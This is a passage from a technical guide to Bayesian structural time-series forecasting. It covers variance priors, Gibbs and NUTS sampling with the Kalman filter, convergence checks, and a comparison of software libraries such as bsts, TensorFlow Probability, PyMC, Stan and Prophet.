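The main advantage of the inverse-gamma prior is that, given a path of the level, the posterior of $\tau^2$ is also inverse-gamma, so a program can draw from it directly. Analysts often set $a$ and $b$ to 0.001 to make the prior vague, but it is not vague near zero. The factor $e^{-b/\tau^2}$ approaches zero there, so a variance below 0.0001 has a prior probability of about four in a billion. This matters little for a series in the thousands, where such a variance is negligible, but the true variance for an interest rate written as a decimal may be below 0.0001.

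The half-normal prior applies to the standard deviation $\tau$ instead. It is a normal distribution cut off at zero, where its density is highest, so a component can stay constant if the data contain no evidence that it moves. Frühwirth-Schnatter and Knaus (2022), in *Sparse Bayesian State-Space and Time-Varying Parameter Models*, recommend an equivalent prior for models in which many coefficients may be constant. They also show how much small variances matter, using 200 simulated observations from a regression with three coefficients, two of them constant. They ran the Kalman smoother with different variances for the constant coefficients. With a variance of $10^{-6}$ per step, the smoother clearly showed that both were constant. With 0.001, the intervals were much wider and no longer showed whether the coefficients moved, because small shocks add up. Over 200 steps, a random walk with a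 variance of 0.001 per step reaches a standard deviation of 0.45, nearly the magnitude of one of the constant coefficients (−0.5).

The two priors give nearly the same posterior for a component that clearly changes over time. The posteriors differ when a component is constant or almost constant, as in Frühwirth-Schnatter and Knaus's model of US inflation, where only one of 18 coefficients changed.

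A half-$t$ prior has heavier tails than the half-normal and allows an occasional very large variance. *Covariate-guided Bayesian mixture model for multivariate time series* (2023) uses one with three degrees of freedom and a scale of 10. The half-$t$ can be written as a mixture of inverse-gamma distributions, so a sampler that depends on inverse-gamma draws can use it with one extra draw per variance.

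An inverse-gamma prior can noticeably change a forecast even with almost fifty years of data. statsmodels' *Fast Bayesian estimation of SARIMAX models* fits 191 quarters of US inflation as a random walk plus an autoregressive component. The maximum likelihood estimate of the random walk's variance is 0.20. With an inverse-gamma prior with $a = b = 1$, the posterior mean is 0.54, with a 94% interval of 0.21 to 1.1. This prior assigns a 0.7% probability to variances at or below the maximum likelihood estimate, so it pushes the posterior upward. Five years ahead, the 95% forecast interval would be about 25% wider under the posterior means than under the maximum likelihood estimates, ignoring uncertainty about the present level.

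### Defaults scaled from the data

A fixed prior can't suit both a series in parts per million and one in billions of dollars, so most packages take the scale from the data. In TensorFlow Probability, any prior that the user doesn't set depends on the scale of the observed series. In bsts, the user states an inverse-gamma prior as a guess $g$ for the standard deviation and a weight $w$, which Scott, in *Prior for a standard deviation or variance*, describes as a prior observation count. In terms of the precision $1/\tau^2$, the prior is

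$$1/\tau^2 \sim \text{Gamma}\!\left(\tfrac{w}{2},\, \tfrac{w g^2}{2}\right).$$

Google's code for the local linear trend in bsts (2011) sets the prior guess for both the level and the slope to 1% of the series' standard deviation and rules out values above the full standard deviation. By default, the guess has the weight of 0.01 observations. With so little weight, the prior spreads its probability almost evenly on a logarithmic scale from about a thousandth of the series' standard deviation to the full standard deviation, although a comment in the code describes it as favoring small values. For the observation noise, a printout in the mailing-list message *bsts posterior distributions* shows a guess equal to the full standard deviation.

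The Mauna Loa record shows how these defaults work on a trending series. From 1966 to 2012, the carbon dioxide concentration had a standard deviation of roughly 21 ppm, mostly because it was rising. The guess for both kinds of shock would therefore be 0.21 ppm a month. That is close to TensorFlow's estimate for the level, 0.180, but over twenty times its estimate for the slope, 0.0094. At the default weight, the mismatch has little effect, because the prior contributes $0.01 \times 0.21^2 \approx 0.0004$ to the sum of squared slope shocks, while 562 months of data contribute about 0.05. If a user raised the weight to 10 to make the prior "more informative", the prior would contribute 0.44, far more than the data.

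The standard deviation of a trending series also grows with the length of the record. Doubling the years of steady growth roughly doubles both the standard deviation and the guess based on it, although the monthly shocks are no larger. pybuc, a Python package that follows bsts, keeps the same default for the level but divides the guess for the slope by ten. For Mauna Loa, that would give about 0.021 ppm, much closer to the estimate. pybuc also multiplies the seasonal guess by ten, on the reasoning that changes from one cycle to the next are larger than changes from one month to the next.

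In pybuc's example, the model with these priors forecast the last twelve months of the airline passenger series with a root-mean-square error of 16.6, compared with 18.0 for a maximum likelihood fit with the same components. A 7% difference in one year of one series is weak evidence for the priors. A separate guess for each component is still sensible, because shocks of the same size have very different effects on the level and the slope.

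### Why short series leave variances uncertain

For the local level model with $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\tau^2 = 0.1$, the usual large-sample formula gives the estimate of $\tau^2$ a standard error of about 0.09 after three years of monthly data, which is almost as large as $\tau^2$ itself. After twenty years, the standard error is still 0.03.

The estimate of the level variance $\tau^2$ is often exactly zero. The correlation between successive changes in the series, $-1/(q+2)$, is −0.476 when $q = \tau^2/\sigma^2 = 0.1$ and −0.5 when the level never moves. With 36 observations, the sample correlation has a standard error of about 0.12, so it often falls below −0.5 by chance. No positive $\tau^2$ can then reproduce it, and the best fit is a constant level. A program that plugs this estimate into the forecast will weight all past observations equally and draw an interval that doesn't widen with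 the horizon. With a continuous prior, the posterior puts all its probability on positive variances, so the interval widens by an amount that depends largely on the prior.

The problem is worse for a stationary component. In *State-space models' dirty little secrets*, Auger-Méthé, Field and colleagues (2016) simulated series of 100 observations from an autoregressive state with $\rho = 0.7$ and observation noise, using seven sizes for the state's shocks. They estimated the parameters by maximum likelihood. In 29.6% of the series, the error in the estimated states was at least 50% larger than with the true parameters. The likelihood was often flat or had two peaks, and many estimates of the noise were close to zero. Using 500 observations reduced these problems but did not eliminate them. Bayesian estimates did not cluster at zero, but they were often biased.

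The local level model had milder problems. *Incorporating measurement error in n = 1 psychological autoregressive modeling* (Schuurman, Houtveen and Hamaker, 2015) explains why. A shock to the state carries over to later observations, while noise affects only one. If $\rho$ is zero, shocks don't carry over either, and no amount of data can separate them from noise. The closer $\rho$ is to 1, the longer each shock lasts and the easier it is to tell from noise.

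A wrong split affects forecasts as well as the plot of components. If 40% of the variance is noise and the fit attributes none to it, an autoregressive coefficient of 0.7 will be estimated at about 0.42, and the forecast will return to the average much too quickly. Outside information about the noise helps a great deal. When Auger-Méthé and colleagues supplied the true size of the noise, the share of series with badly estimated states fell from 29.6% to 5.0%. A forecaster who knows a survey's sampling error or an instrument's precision can put that information in the prior.

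### Checking a prior by simulation

It is hard to judge from a formula whether a prior on $\sigma_\delta$ is reasonable. Simulated series are easier to judge:

1. Draw one value of each parameter from its prior.
2. Run the two model equations forward for as many steps as the real series has.
3. Repeat about a hundred times and plot the results.
4. Compare them with what is plausible for this kind of series, such as its range, its largest yearly change and its seasonal swing.

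TensorFlow's *tfp.sts.StructuralTimeSeries* includes a few lines of code that draw 100 series of 200 steps from a local linear trend. Changes within each series are more useful to examine than absolute values, because the starting level has its own prior.

This check shows the problem with using the same guess for level and slope shocks. If both have a standard deviation equal to 1% of the series' standard deviation, then over 200 steps the level shocks move the series by about 0.14 standard deviations and the slope shocks by about 16. The slope shocks would need to be about 0.06% of the series' standard deviation to move it by one standard deviation. The bsts default also allows slope shocks much larger than its guess, and about half of the series simulated from it would wander by almost 50 standard deviations or more. The default hardly affects the posterior when there are decades of data,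 but a forecaster with three years of data should replace it.

### Gibbs sampling

A Gibbs sampler splits the unknowns into groups and draws each group in turn, given the current values of the others. bsts uses this method because each group is easy to draw once the others are fixed. Scott and Varian describe three stages in each iteration.

The first draws a whole path of the states, given the variances and coefficients, by simulation smoothing. Instead of the backward sampling in the earlier example, bsts simulates an artificial series together with its states, runs the smoother on the artificial data, and subtracts the smoothed states from the simulated ones. The difference is random error with the right covariance, because in a linear Gaussian model the uncertainty about the states doesn't depend on the observed values. bsts then adds this error to the smoothed states of the real series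 to get the draw.

The second stage draws the variances of the shocks. Once the path is fixed, the shocks are known, and the draw depends on them only through their count and sum of squares. In the earlier three-observation example, the sampled path was 11.4, 11.8 and 11, so the shocks are 0.4 and −0.8 and their sum of squares is 0.80. With the default prior weight and a small prior guess, the new precision comes from a gamma distribution with shape 1.005 and rate 0.40. Its mean is about 2.5, which corresponds to a variance of 0.4.

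In the third stage, the program subtracts the trend and the seasonal component from the data, which leaves an ordinary regression. It goes through the inclusion indicators one at a time and draws each given the others, with the coefficients and the noise variance integrated out. Then it draws the noise variance and the coefficients of the included predictors. The matrices involve only those predictors, so the program can handle hundreds of candidates if most are out of the model at any time.

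The sampler needs no gradients or step size, but successive draws can be very similar. With 240 months of data, the path determines the variance of the level shocks to within about 9%. The new variance is therefore close to the average squared shock of the old path, and the next path will have shocks of about the same size. If the posterior for the variance spans a factor of ten, the sampler may need several hundred iterations to cross that range once. Short runs can look stable because they have covered only part of it.

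### The Kalman filter with NUTS

The second method integrates out the states with the filter and samples only the parameters. NUTS treats the negative log posterior as a landscape and simulates a ball rolling over it. In each iteration, the program gives the ball a random push, follows it in small steps until the path starts to turn back, and picks one of the points on the path. Because the gradient steers the ball, it can travel far and still end at a plausible set of parameters. Each step requires running the filter and calculating its gradient once. Variances must be positive, so programs usually sample their logarithms. If the user wants the past states, simulation smoothing recovers them afterwards.

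The statsmodels inflation example uses this approach, with PyMC as the sampler. Sampling three parameters with two chains of 3,600 iterations each took 238 seconds, using code that PyMC could not fully compile. The 6,000 draws it kept had an effective sample size of about 4,000. Gibbs sampling often gives a much smaller effective sample size for a variance from the same number of draws.

A simpler method, random-walk Metropolis, proposes a random change to the parameters and accepts it with a probability that depends on the posterior. It needs no gradient and works well enough for four variances. According to the NUTS paper, as quoted by statsmodels, the computation needed for an independent draw grows with roughly the square of the number of parameters for random-walk Metropolis, but only with the power 5/4 for gradient-based sampling. Going from 4 parameters to 40 would therefore multiply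 the computation by about 100 for random-walk Metropolis and about 18 for gradient-based sampling. Gradient-based sampling helps most in models with many regression coefficients or many related series.

### Sampling states and parameters together

General-purpose software can also treat every state as another parameter. This requires no filter and lets the user write almost any model, but the posterior has the same kind of funnel shape as with the horseshoe prior. If $\tau$ falls from 0.1 to 0.01, all 239 monthly changes in the level must shrink by a factor of ten. NUTS uses one step size after its warm-up, and no single size suits both the wide and narrow parts of the funnel.

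Rescaling the states removes the funnel when the data contain little information about individual states. Instead of the level itself, the program samples standard normal shocks $z_t$ and computes

$$\mu_{t+1} = \mu_t + \tau z_t, \qquad z_t \sim N(0,1).$$

The prior for $z_t$ doesn't depend on $\tau$, so it keeps its width when $\tau$ is small. Statisticians call this form the non-centered parameterization and the original form the centered one. Both describe the same model.

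Rescaling can also make sampling harder when the observation noise is tiny. The data then fix the level at every date, so $z_t$ must equal the observed change divided by $\tau$. A 10% increase in $\tau$ requires every $z_t$ to shrink by about 9% at the same time. The centered form works better in that case. A rough rule is to rescale only the components that move slowly under heavy noise.

Frühwirth-Schnatter and Knaus also use the rescaled form to infer whether a component moves at all. Since $\tau$ multiplies the rescaled path, it acts like a regression coefficient, and they let it take either sign. They can then give $\tau$ any shrinkage prior for coefficients, including the spike and slab and the horseshoe. Changing the sign of both $\tau$ and the path leaves the fit unchanged, so the posterior of $\tau$ is symmetric. It typically has two separate peaks if the component moves and a single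 peak at zero if it doesn't.

### Variational inference

Variational inference approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution, usually one that treats all unknowns as independent. This makes the fit fast, but neighboring states are strongly correlated, and ignoring that correlation understates the uncertainty in each one.

In the three-observation example, with $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\tau^2 = 0.5$, the exact variance of the last level is 0.5, and the best independent approximation gives 0.33. The error grows when the level moves slowly. With $\tau^2 = 0.01$, the exact variance in the middle of a long series is 0.050 and the approximation gives 0.005, so the intervals for the level are less than a third of their proper width.

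Approximating the states can also make the parameter estimates less accurate. *Variational Bayes in State Space Models* (Frazier, Loaiza-Maya and Martin, 2021) proves for a simple linear Gaussian model that, with a fairly natural approximation for the states, the estimated parameters generally do not converge to their true values as the series grows. In the paper's numerical comparisons, methods that approximated the states were noticeably less accurate than those that did not, which came close to exact Bayesian inference. Forecast accuracy was often similar over short test periods but differed meaningfully over long ones in some settings.

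For a Gaussian structural model, it is practical to integrate out the states exactly with the Kalman filter and approximate only the posterior over the few parameters. TensorFlow Probability does this for its standard models. The result may still be somewhat too confident if the approximation ignores correlations between parameters, but it avoids the much larger error of treating the states as independent.

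### Three algorithms on the same posterior

Sørensen's 2026 study of dynamic structural equation models, in which unobserved traits of many people vary over time, is a direct test of what the filter contributes. It compares three algorithms that all target the same posterior:

- NUTS on the parameters, with the Kalman filter for the states;
- NUTS on the states and parameters together;
- a Gibbs sampler that updates the states one at a time.

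The second algorithm shows whether any gain comes from the filter or from NUTS. Sørensen measured efficiency by effective sample size per minute. The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would be as informative as the correlated draws.

In the simplest simulated model, each of 50 or 100 people had one trait, measured with noise at 50 to 200 points in time. NUTS with the filter was 14 to 45 times as efficient as the Gibbs sampler and 14 to 30 times as efficient as NUTS without the filter. For 100 people and 200 time points, reaching an effective sample size of 1,000 took a median of 20 minutes with the filter, 289 minutes with the Gibbs sampler and 377 minutes with NUTS without the filter. With three measurements of the trait at each time point, NUTS with the filter was only about three times as efficient as the Gibbs sampler, because precise measurements leave less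 correlation between neighboring states and sampling them one at a time then loses less efficiency.

Sørensen then used the mood data described earlier, which contain eight ratings per occasion. The model had two traits per person, or 60,000 unobserved values in total, and 28% of the responses were missing. Sørensen ran each algorithm with four chains on a computing cluster.

| | NUTS with filter | NUTS on everything | Gibbs |
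|---|---|---|---|
| Running time (hours) | 22 | 62 | 87 |
| Draws kept | 8,000 | 8,000 | 176,000 |
| Smallest effective sample size | 492 | 4.9 | 9.2 |
| Projected hours to reach 1,000 | 44 | 12,516 | 9,535 |

The two projections of over a year are very uncertain, because an effective sample size below ten is a poor estimate. Even so, NUTS with the filter was clearly the only practical option. Sørensen suspects that the missing responses widened the gap. The filter skips them, while the Gibbs sampler had to draw 67,440 missing values in every iteration.

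The mathematics is the same in forecasting, so integrating out the states should help any Gaussian structural model sampled with NUTS, especially one with a slow level, heavy noise or many gaps. However, the factor of 217 over the Gibbs sampler does not apply to bsts, which draws the whole state path at once. Sørensen expects even such a sampler to produce strongly correlated draws in these models, because the paths and the parameters depend on each other, but did not test one.

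The size of the problem also differs. A single monthly series has a few hundred unknown states and a few variances, so even an inefficient method may finish in minutes. The filter in the study needed only two states per person. With 29 seasonal states, each run of the filter is much slower, which reduces its advantage. A retailer with thousands of related series and shared parameters is closer to Sørensen's setting than an analyst with one series. The study compared only the speed of fitting, and all three algorithms would give the same forecasts if they ran long enough.

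### Counts and binary outcomes

A shop that sells 0, 2 or 1 units a day doesn't have normally distributed noise. A common model for such counts is

$$y_t \sim \text{Poisson}(\lambda_t), \qquad \log\lambda_t = \mu_t + s_t,$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the expected count. For a yes-or-no outcome, the structural model describes the log-odds instead. The states still follow the same linear equations, but the integral over them no longer has a closed form, so the Kalman filter can't compute the exact likelihood. For large counts this may not matter. A Poisson variable with a mean of 400 is nearly normal, and an ordinary model of its logarithm is usually adequate.

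TensorFlow's *Approximate inference for STS models with non-Gaussian observations* generates 30 daily counts that fall from about 33 to about 8 and models their underlying rate with a local linear trend. It keeps the rate positive with the softplus function $\log(1+e^x)$ instead of the exponential. Softplus is nearly linear for positive values of $x$, so a steady slope adds a constant number of units per day rather than compounding.

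NUTS must now sample all 30 daily rates along with the parameters, which took 24.8 seconds in a short run. Variational inference took 11.4 seconds, but it treats the rates as independent, which TensorFlow warns can understate uncertainty. The example recommends it mainly for prototypes. To forecast, the program extends each sampled path of rates and draws a Poisson count from every future rate, so the forecast contains only non-negative whole numbers.

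Binary data contain much less information than counts. When the probability is near 50%, one binary outcome gives as much information about the log-odds as a normal measurement with variance 4. When the probability is 2%, the equivalent variance rises to about 50. A count with a mean of 20 has an equivalent variance of only 0.05 for the logarithm of its rate. The prior on the level's variance therefore matters even more for binary data.

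A Gibbs sampler can handle binary outcomes by adding an unobserved normal variable for each observation, which is positive when the outcome is yes. Given these variables, the model is linear and Gaussian again, so simulation smoothing works as before. But as Sørensen points out, the filter can't integrate out the added variables, so the program has to sample each one.

The Laplace approximation is one of two other methods that avoid sampling the states alongside the parameters. Like KFAS, it fits a normal distribution around the most probable path of the states, but it uses that distribution to approximate the likelihood without the correcting weights. It is fast and works with gradients, but the posterior is only approximate. The error tends to be largest for rare events and very small counts, where the true distribution of the states is skewed.

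A particle filter represents the distribution of the state by many simulated values, called particles. At each date it moves every particle forward with a random shock, weights it by the density of the new observation, and resamples so that particles with higher weights are copied more often. The product of the average weights across dates is an unbiased estimate of the likelihood. Hargreaves, Li and colleagues (2025), in *State Space Model Programming in Turing.jl*, use this estimate inside a Metropolis algorithm, a method called particle MCMC. The method still targets the exact posterior because the errors in the estimate average out. NUTS can't use this likelihood estimate because it is too noisy.

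Particle methods need a lot of computation. In a test with 100,000 particles, Hargreaves and colleagues measured 678 milliseconds per time step on a CPU and 8.5 on a GPU. At those speeds, 5,000 likelihood evaluations for a series of 240 months would take over nine days on the CPU and under three hours on the GPU. A simple count model needs far fewer particles, but particle MCMC is mainly worth the extra computation when the states evolve nonlinearly.

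### Convergence checks

An MCMC program will return draws and a forecast whether or not it has explored the posterior. The standard safeguard is to run at least four chains from different starting points and compare them. The statistic $\hat R$ does this by comparing the variance between chains with the variance within them. In its basic form, for long chains,

$$\hat R \approx \sqrt{1 + \frac{\text{variance of the chain means}}{\text{average variance within a chain}}}.$$

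R-hat values close to 1 mean that the chains agree. Older guidance accepted 1.1, and the statsmodels example still mentions 1.2. At 1.2, the chain means differ by about two thirds of the posterior standard deviation, which is far too much for a reliable interval. The current recommendation is 1.01, where they differ by about a seventh of a standard deviation.

When $\hat R$ is too high, plots of the chains show which remedy to try. If the chains drift slowly through the same range, a longer run or a rescaled model may be enough. If each chain stays in its own region, more draws seldom help. The data may support two explanations, such as a moving level with little noise and a fixed level with a lot of it, in which case the analyst needs a more informative prior or a simpler model. Poor starting values can also be the cause. In one of Sørensen's models, the default starting values led the chains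 into regions where the process was not stationary, and starting the autoregressive coefficients at zero fixed this.

The error of a posterior mean estimated from the draws is the posterior standard deviation divided by the square root of the effective sample size, so an effective sample size of 400 gives an error of 5% of that standard deviation. Sørensen cites 400 as a sensible minimum for means and about 1,000 for intervals, whose ends depend on the few draws in the tails. With 400 independent draws from a normal forecast, the lower end of a 95% interval has an error of about 13% of the standard deviation. Software therefore reports separate effective sample sizes for the bulk and the tails of the distribution. If the effective sample size is too low but $\hat R$ is fine, the simplest fix is to run the sampler longer. If that would take days, it is better to integrate out the states or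 rescale them. Discarding all but every tenth draw saves memory but doesn't add information.

Divergences occur only in gradient-based samplers such as NUTS. They mean that the simulated trajectory left its true path because the step was too long for the local shape of the posterior, usually in the neck of a funnel. Even a few can matter, because the sampler may be missing the region where a component hardly changes over time, which would make the forecast intervals too wide.

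The usual first remedy for divergences is to raise the target acceptance rate, which shortens the sampler's steps. Sørensen could leave it at 0.80 when NUTS was combined with the filter, but had to raise it to between 0.95 and 0.99 when NUTS sampled the states as well as the parameters. If divergences persist, the analyst should rescale the states or integrate them out. *Priors for dynamic multivariate panel models* also suggests a gamma prior with shape 2 for the standard deviation, whose density is zero at zero. This keeps the sampler away from values near zero, but it changes the model, because the component can no longer be constant. If the component may in fact be constant, it is more informative to compare forecasts with its variance fixed at zero and with its variance estimated.

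A Gibbs sampler produces no divergence warnings, so the analyst has to rely on $\hat R$ and the effective sample size to detect problems. Variational inference has none of these checks, and a flat loss curve shows only that the optimizer has finished, not that the approximation is good. The analyst can run NUTS on a few representative series and compare the widths of the forecast intervals before relying on variational inference for the rest.

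## Choosing a library and building the model into a larger system

Most analysts use a library instead of writing their own Kalman filter or sampler. They choose the model's components, and the library assembles the matrices, runs the filter and passes the likelihood to a sampler. Libraries differ mainly in the components they supply, the kinds of data they accept and how actively their developers maintain them.

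### How components combine in code

In these libraries, a component is an object with a list of parameters, a prior for each, and a rule for building the component's matrices. In TensorFlow Probability, the object is only a specification, according to TensorFlow's documentation. Once the program has parameter values, it calls a function that fills in the matrices and returns an ordinary linear Gaussian state-space model. A sampler repeats this for every set of parameters it tries.

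To add two components, the library stacks their states and places their matrices in diagonal blocks. In the carbon dioxide example, the trend's 2 × 2 block and the season's 11 × 11 block give 13 states. The library also joins the lists of parameters and priors, which in this example gives two variances for the trend, one for the season and one for the observation noise. The code for the trend never refers to the season, so a developer can write and test a holiday component once and add it to any model.

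In TensorFlow Probability, the model takes three lines, and fitting and forecasting take two more:

```python
import tensorflow_probability as tfp

trend = tfp.sts.LocalLinearTrend(observed_time_series=y)
season = tfp.sts.Seasonal(num_seasons=12, observed_time_series=y)
model = tfp.sts.Sum([trend, season], observed_time_series=y)

draws, _ = tfp.sts.fit_with_hmc(model, y)
forecast = tfp.sts.forecast(model, y, parameter_samples=draws,
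                            num_steps_forecast=12)
```

The components use the series `y` only to scale their default priors. `Sum` adds the observation noise, and `fit_with_hmc` samples the parameters with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the method that NUTS refines. The same classes exist for JAX, where functions that draw random numbers also need a seed.

The equivalent in PyMC uses the state-space module of a companion package, pymc-extras:

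```python
import pymc as pm
from pymc_extras.statespace import structural as st

trend = st.LevelTrendComponent(order=2, innovations_order=2)
season = st.TimeSeasonality(season_length=12, name="annual")
noise = st.MeasurementError()
model = (trend + season + noise).build()

with pm.Model(coords=model.coords):
    # declare one prior for each name in model.param_names
    model.build_statespace_graph(y)
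    draws = pm.sample()
```

Older examples import the same module from `pymc_experimental`, the package's former name. According to PyMC's *LevelTrendComponent*, `order` sets how many terms the trend has: 1 for a level, 2 for a level and a slope, 3 for a curve. The second argument, `innovations_order`, sets how many of these terms receive random shocks.

The two versions can produce different forecasts because TensorFlow Probability supplies any prior the user leaves out, whereas PyMC requires the user to write one for each parameter, including the starting states. Writing them takes longer, but it avoids a default that doesn't suit a trending series.

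PyMC also requires the user to add observation noise as a component. An example in the documentation for its seasonal component combines a random-walk level with a fixed monthly pattern but omits noise, which sets $\sigma^2$ to zero. Every departure from the seasonal pattern then becomes a lasting change in the level, so anyone who copies the example for noisy sales data will get forecasts that jump to follow the latest observation.

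Forecasting reuses the same objects. TensorFlow Probability builds a second state-space model for the future dates and uses the distribution of the last state as its starting prior, which its documentation describes as "today's prior is yesterday's posterior". The new model also needs the correct starting time step. If the record starts in January and ends in October, a forecast that started from step 0 would apply January's effect to November. The `forecast` function sets the starting step automatically, but a user who builds the model by hand must set it explicitly.

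### What each library offers

bsts, TensorFlow Probability, pymc-extras and statsmodels come with ready-made trends and seasonal patterns. Scott's bsts has the widest choice for a single series, including holidays, heavy-tailed trends and the spike-and-slab regression. TensorFlow's list of components includes static, sparse and changing regressions, two kinds of seasonal pattern and ARIMA models, but no holiday component, so the user must supply holidays as explanatory variables.

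statsmodels fits its models by maximum likelihood, which usually takes seconds. In statsmodels' *Seasonality in time series data*, for example, the model has a level and two seasonal patterns of different lengths. The resulting forecast treats the estimated variances as exact, so its intervals leave out parameter uncertainty. A user who wants to include it doesn't have to rewrite the model. *Unobserved Components Model as a Bayesian Model with PyMC* shows how to wrap a statsmodels model so that PyMC proposes the parameters and statsmodels runs the filter. The analyst can then compare the two forecasts knowing that the state-space matrices are the same.

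With Stan, dynestyx and the Julia packages for Turing.jl, the user writes more of the equations. In Stan, the user can declare the states as parameters, code a Kalman filter or use a built-in density for linear Gaussian models. The built-in density requires matrices that are constant over time, so it doesn't suit a regression whose predictors enter through $Z_t$. Stan is a reasonable choice for an unusual model that an analyst expects to keep for years, because every assumption appears in the code.

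dynestyx is the newest of these tools. Waxman, Batenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Dynestyx*, present it as an extension of NumPyro, a probabilistic programming framework built on JAX. The user writes the model as a function that doesn't mention any inference method, and chooses the filter and the sampler separately. An analyst could start with normal noise and an exact Kalman filter, then switch to Poisson counts and a particle filter by changing the observation distribution and the filter. The rest of the program would stay the same.

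The state in dynestyx can also evolve in continuous time. A continuous local level changes by a normally distributed amount with variance $\tau^2\Delta$ over any gap of length $\Delta$. Measurements at irregular times therefore don't need the extremely fine grid that Sørensen warned about.

Waxman and colleagues list 44 combinations of filter and sampler. They found no earlier publication for 21 of them, so nearly half have little track record. They also report no timings or accuracy tests. For a standard Gaussian model, dynestyx mostly offers more flexibility than the user needs, and the user has to write the trend and seasonal matrices by hand.

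Hargreaves and colleagues built the Julia packages SSMProblems and GeneralisedFilters on a similar principle. The user defines the state's dynamics and the observation process separately and can replace either one. Their most distinctive feature is a filter that represents part of the state with particles and computes the rest exactly. If the noise variance changes over time, for instance, each particle can carry its own variance while a Kalman filter tracks the level and season given that variance. This takes far fewer particles than simulating the whole state. One of the case studies estimates the trend in inflation.

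| Library | Language | Components | Fitting | Several series | Non-normal data | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bsts | R | Trends, seasons, holidays, regressions | Gibbs sampling | Several observations per date with a shared state | Binary, counts, Student's $t$ | 0.9.11, September 2025 |
| TensorFlow Probability | Python (TensorFlow or JAX) | Trends, seasons, autoregression, regressions | Kalman filter with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo or variational inference | Batches, with separate or shared parameters | By sampling the states | 0.25.0, November 2024 |
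| pymc-extras | Python (PyMC) | Trends, seasons, cycles, autoregression, regression | Kalman filter with NUTS | Yes, in recent versions | Not in the state-space module | 0.10.0, March 2026 |
| dynestyx | Python (NumPyro) | User writes the equations | Choice of filter and sampler | Yes, including varying parameters | Yes | Introduced June 2026 |
| SSMProblems and GeneralisedFilters | Julia (Turing.jl) | User writes the equations | Kalman or particle filter, particle MCMC | Yes | Yes | Introduced May 2025 |
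| Stan | Stan, called from R or Python | User writes the equations | NUTS and others | User writes the model | By sampling the states | 2.38, January 2026 |
| statsmodels | Python | Trends, seasons, cycles, autoregression, regression | Maximum likelihood | In separate model classes | No | Documentation rebuilt July 2026 |

### Which projects are still active

A forecasting system may run for years, so a library's maintenance matters about as much as its features. TensorFlow Probability is the main concern because its releases have slowed. piwheels' release list shows four or five stable versions a year from 2021 to 2023 and only two in 2024. At the end of April 2026, DepScope's package index still listed version 0.25.0, from November 2024, as the latest.

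Google tested that version with TensorFlow 2.18 and JAX 0.4.35, according to TensorFlow Probability's *Release notes*. It doesn't work with Keras 3, the neural network library that comes with newer versions of TensorFlow, so users must also install Keras 2.

TensorFlow Probability is still being developed. DepScope's *tfp_nightly* shows an automatic build of the next version, 0.26, from May 3, 2026. In February, Google published a frozen copy of the library on the Python Package Index, called meridian-tfp-frozen, for Meridian, its software for measuring the effects of advertising (PyPI, 2026). Google gave no reason for the copy, but it probably keeps Meridian working while the main library changes. Other users can protect themselves in the same way by pinning the versions of TensorFlow Probability, TensorFlow and JAX together.

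PyMC is more active. DepScope's *pymc-extras* dates version 0.10.0 to March 19, 2026, and Ecosyste.ms lists version 6.0.1 of PyMC itself from June. The developers describe pymc-extras as a home for additions that may not belong in the main package, and its version number is still below 1, so function names may change between releases. Jesse Grabowski, a core PyMC developer, teaches the module from scratch in a conference talk, PyData Berlin's *A Beginner's Guide to State Space Modeling* (2025).

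Version 0.9.11 of bsts came out in September 2025 (Scott, 2025). The package is mature but depends heavily on one maintainer, and several other packages, including CausalImpact, depend on it. Stan's developers keep to a regular release schedule, and in *Planning the 2.39 release* (2026) they proposed May 18 for that version, four months after 2.38. The examples in statsmodels' documentation were also current in 2026, with the output of the inflation example dated July 28.

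For an ordinary series with normal noise, pymc-extras is now the natural choice in Python and bsts in R, especially if the analyst has many candidate predictors. TensorFlow Probability still makes sense for a team that already uses TensorFlow or JAX and has thousands of series to fit in batches. Small counts are easy to handle in bsts, while nonlinear dynamics call for Stan, dynestyx or the Julia packages. In any case, fitting the model by maximum likelihood in statsmodels first is worthwhile because it quickly reveals mistakes in the data or the choice of components.

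### Prophet and other models with fixed coefficients

Prophet, which Sean Taylor and Benjamin Letham released at Facebook in 2017, produces a similar-looking decomposition into trend, season and holidays. Scott describes its method as regularized regression. Prophet has no evolving state. Its trend is a line that can bend at certain dates $c_j$, called changepoints, and its seasonal pattern is a sum of sine and cosine waves:

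$$y_t = a + bt + \sum_j d_j \max(0,\,t-c_j) + \sum_k \left(f_k\cos\tfrac{2\pi kt}{S} + g_k\sin\tfrac{2\pi kt}{S}\right) + \varepsilon_t .$$

The coefficient $d_j$ is the change in slope at changepoint $j$, and a prior pulls most of these changes toward zero. Statisticians call this kind of formula a basis expansion because it builds a curve from a fixed set of simpler ones.

CausalPy, a Python package for estimating the effects of interventions, includes a model of the same form called *BayesianBasisExpansionTimeSeries*. By default, it uses 10 changepoints and 3 sine-cosine pairs for the yearly pattern. The documentation calls it a "Bayesian Structural Time Series Model", although its seasonal pattern and regression coefficients stay fixed over time. The default prior for the noise is half-normal with a scale of 5, whatever the units of the data. This effectively rules out realistic noise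 for sales in the thousands, so such data needs rescaling or a different prior.

Fixed coefficients make the calculation much faster. Without the prior and the noise, the default CausalPy model is a regression with 18 coefficients. Calculating its fitted curve for ten years of daily data takes about 66,000 multiplications, which a computer can do in any order. A structural model with a local linear trend and three wave pairs has 8 states. For the same data, its prediction steps alone take about 3.7 million multiplications in general-purpose code, and the steps must run one day after another. The regression also needs no special treatment for missing or irregular dates.

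The drawback is that the regression's forecast adapts more slowly, because the latest observation affects tomorrow's forecast only through the coefficients. Suppose the departures from the fitted curve have a standard deviation of $s$ and a correlation of 0.9 from one day to the next. A model that tracks these departures can forecast tomorrow with an error of about $0.44s$, while the regression's error is still $s$. The difference shrinks at longer horizons as the current departure decays.

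The effect on forecast intervals is larger. For a straight line fitted to ten years of monthly data with a noise variance of 1, the 95% interval is ±2.00 at 12 months and ±2.05 at 48. The local linear trend in the earlier comparison had intervals of ±5.3 and ±37.3. The regression's interval hardly widens because the formula has no future shocks to the trend, only uncertainty about fixed coefficients. Changepoints make the interval somewhat wider because fewer data determine the final slope, but CausalPy's formula still assumes that this slope continues forever.

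Prophet deals with this by simulating new changepoints in the future, about as often and as large as those it found in the past. If a changepoint occurs with probability $r$ at each step and the average absolute change in slope is $\lambda$, the changes follow a double-exponential distribution with variance $2\lambda^2$. Their contribution to the forecast variance is

$$2r\lambda^2\,\frac{(h-1)\,h\,(2h-1)}{6},$$

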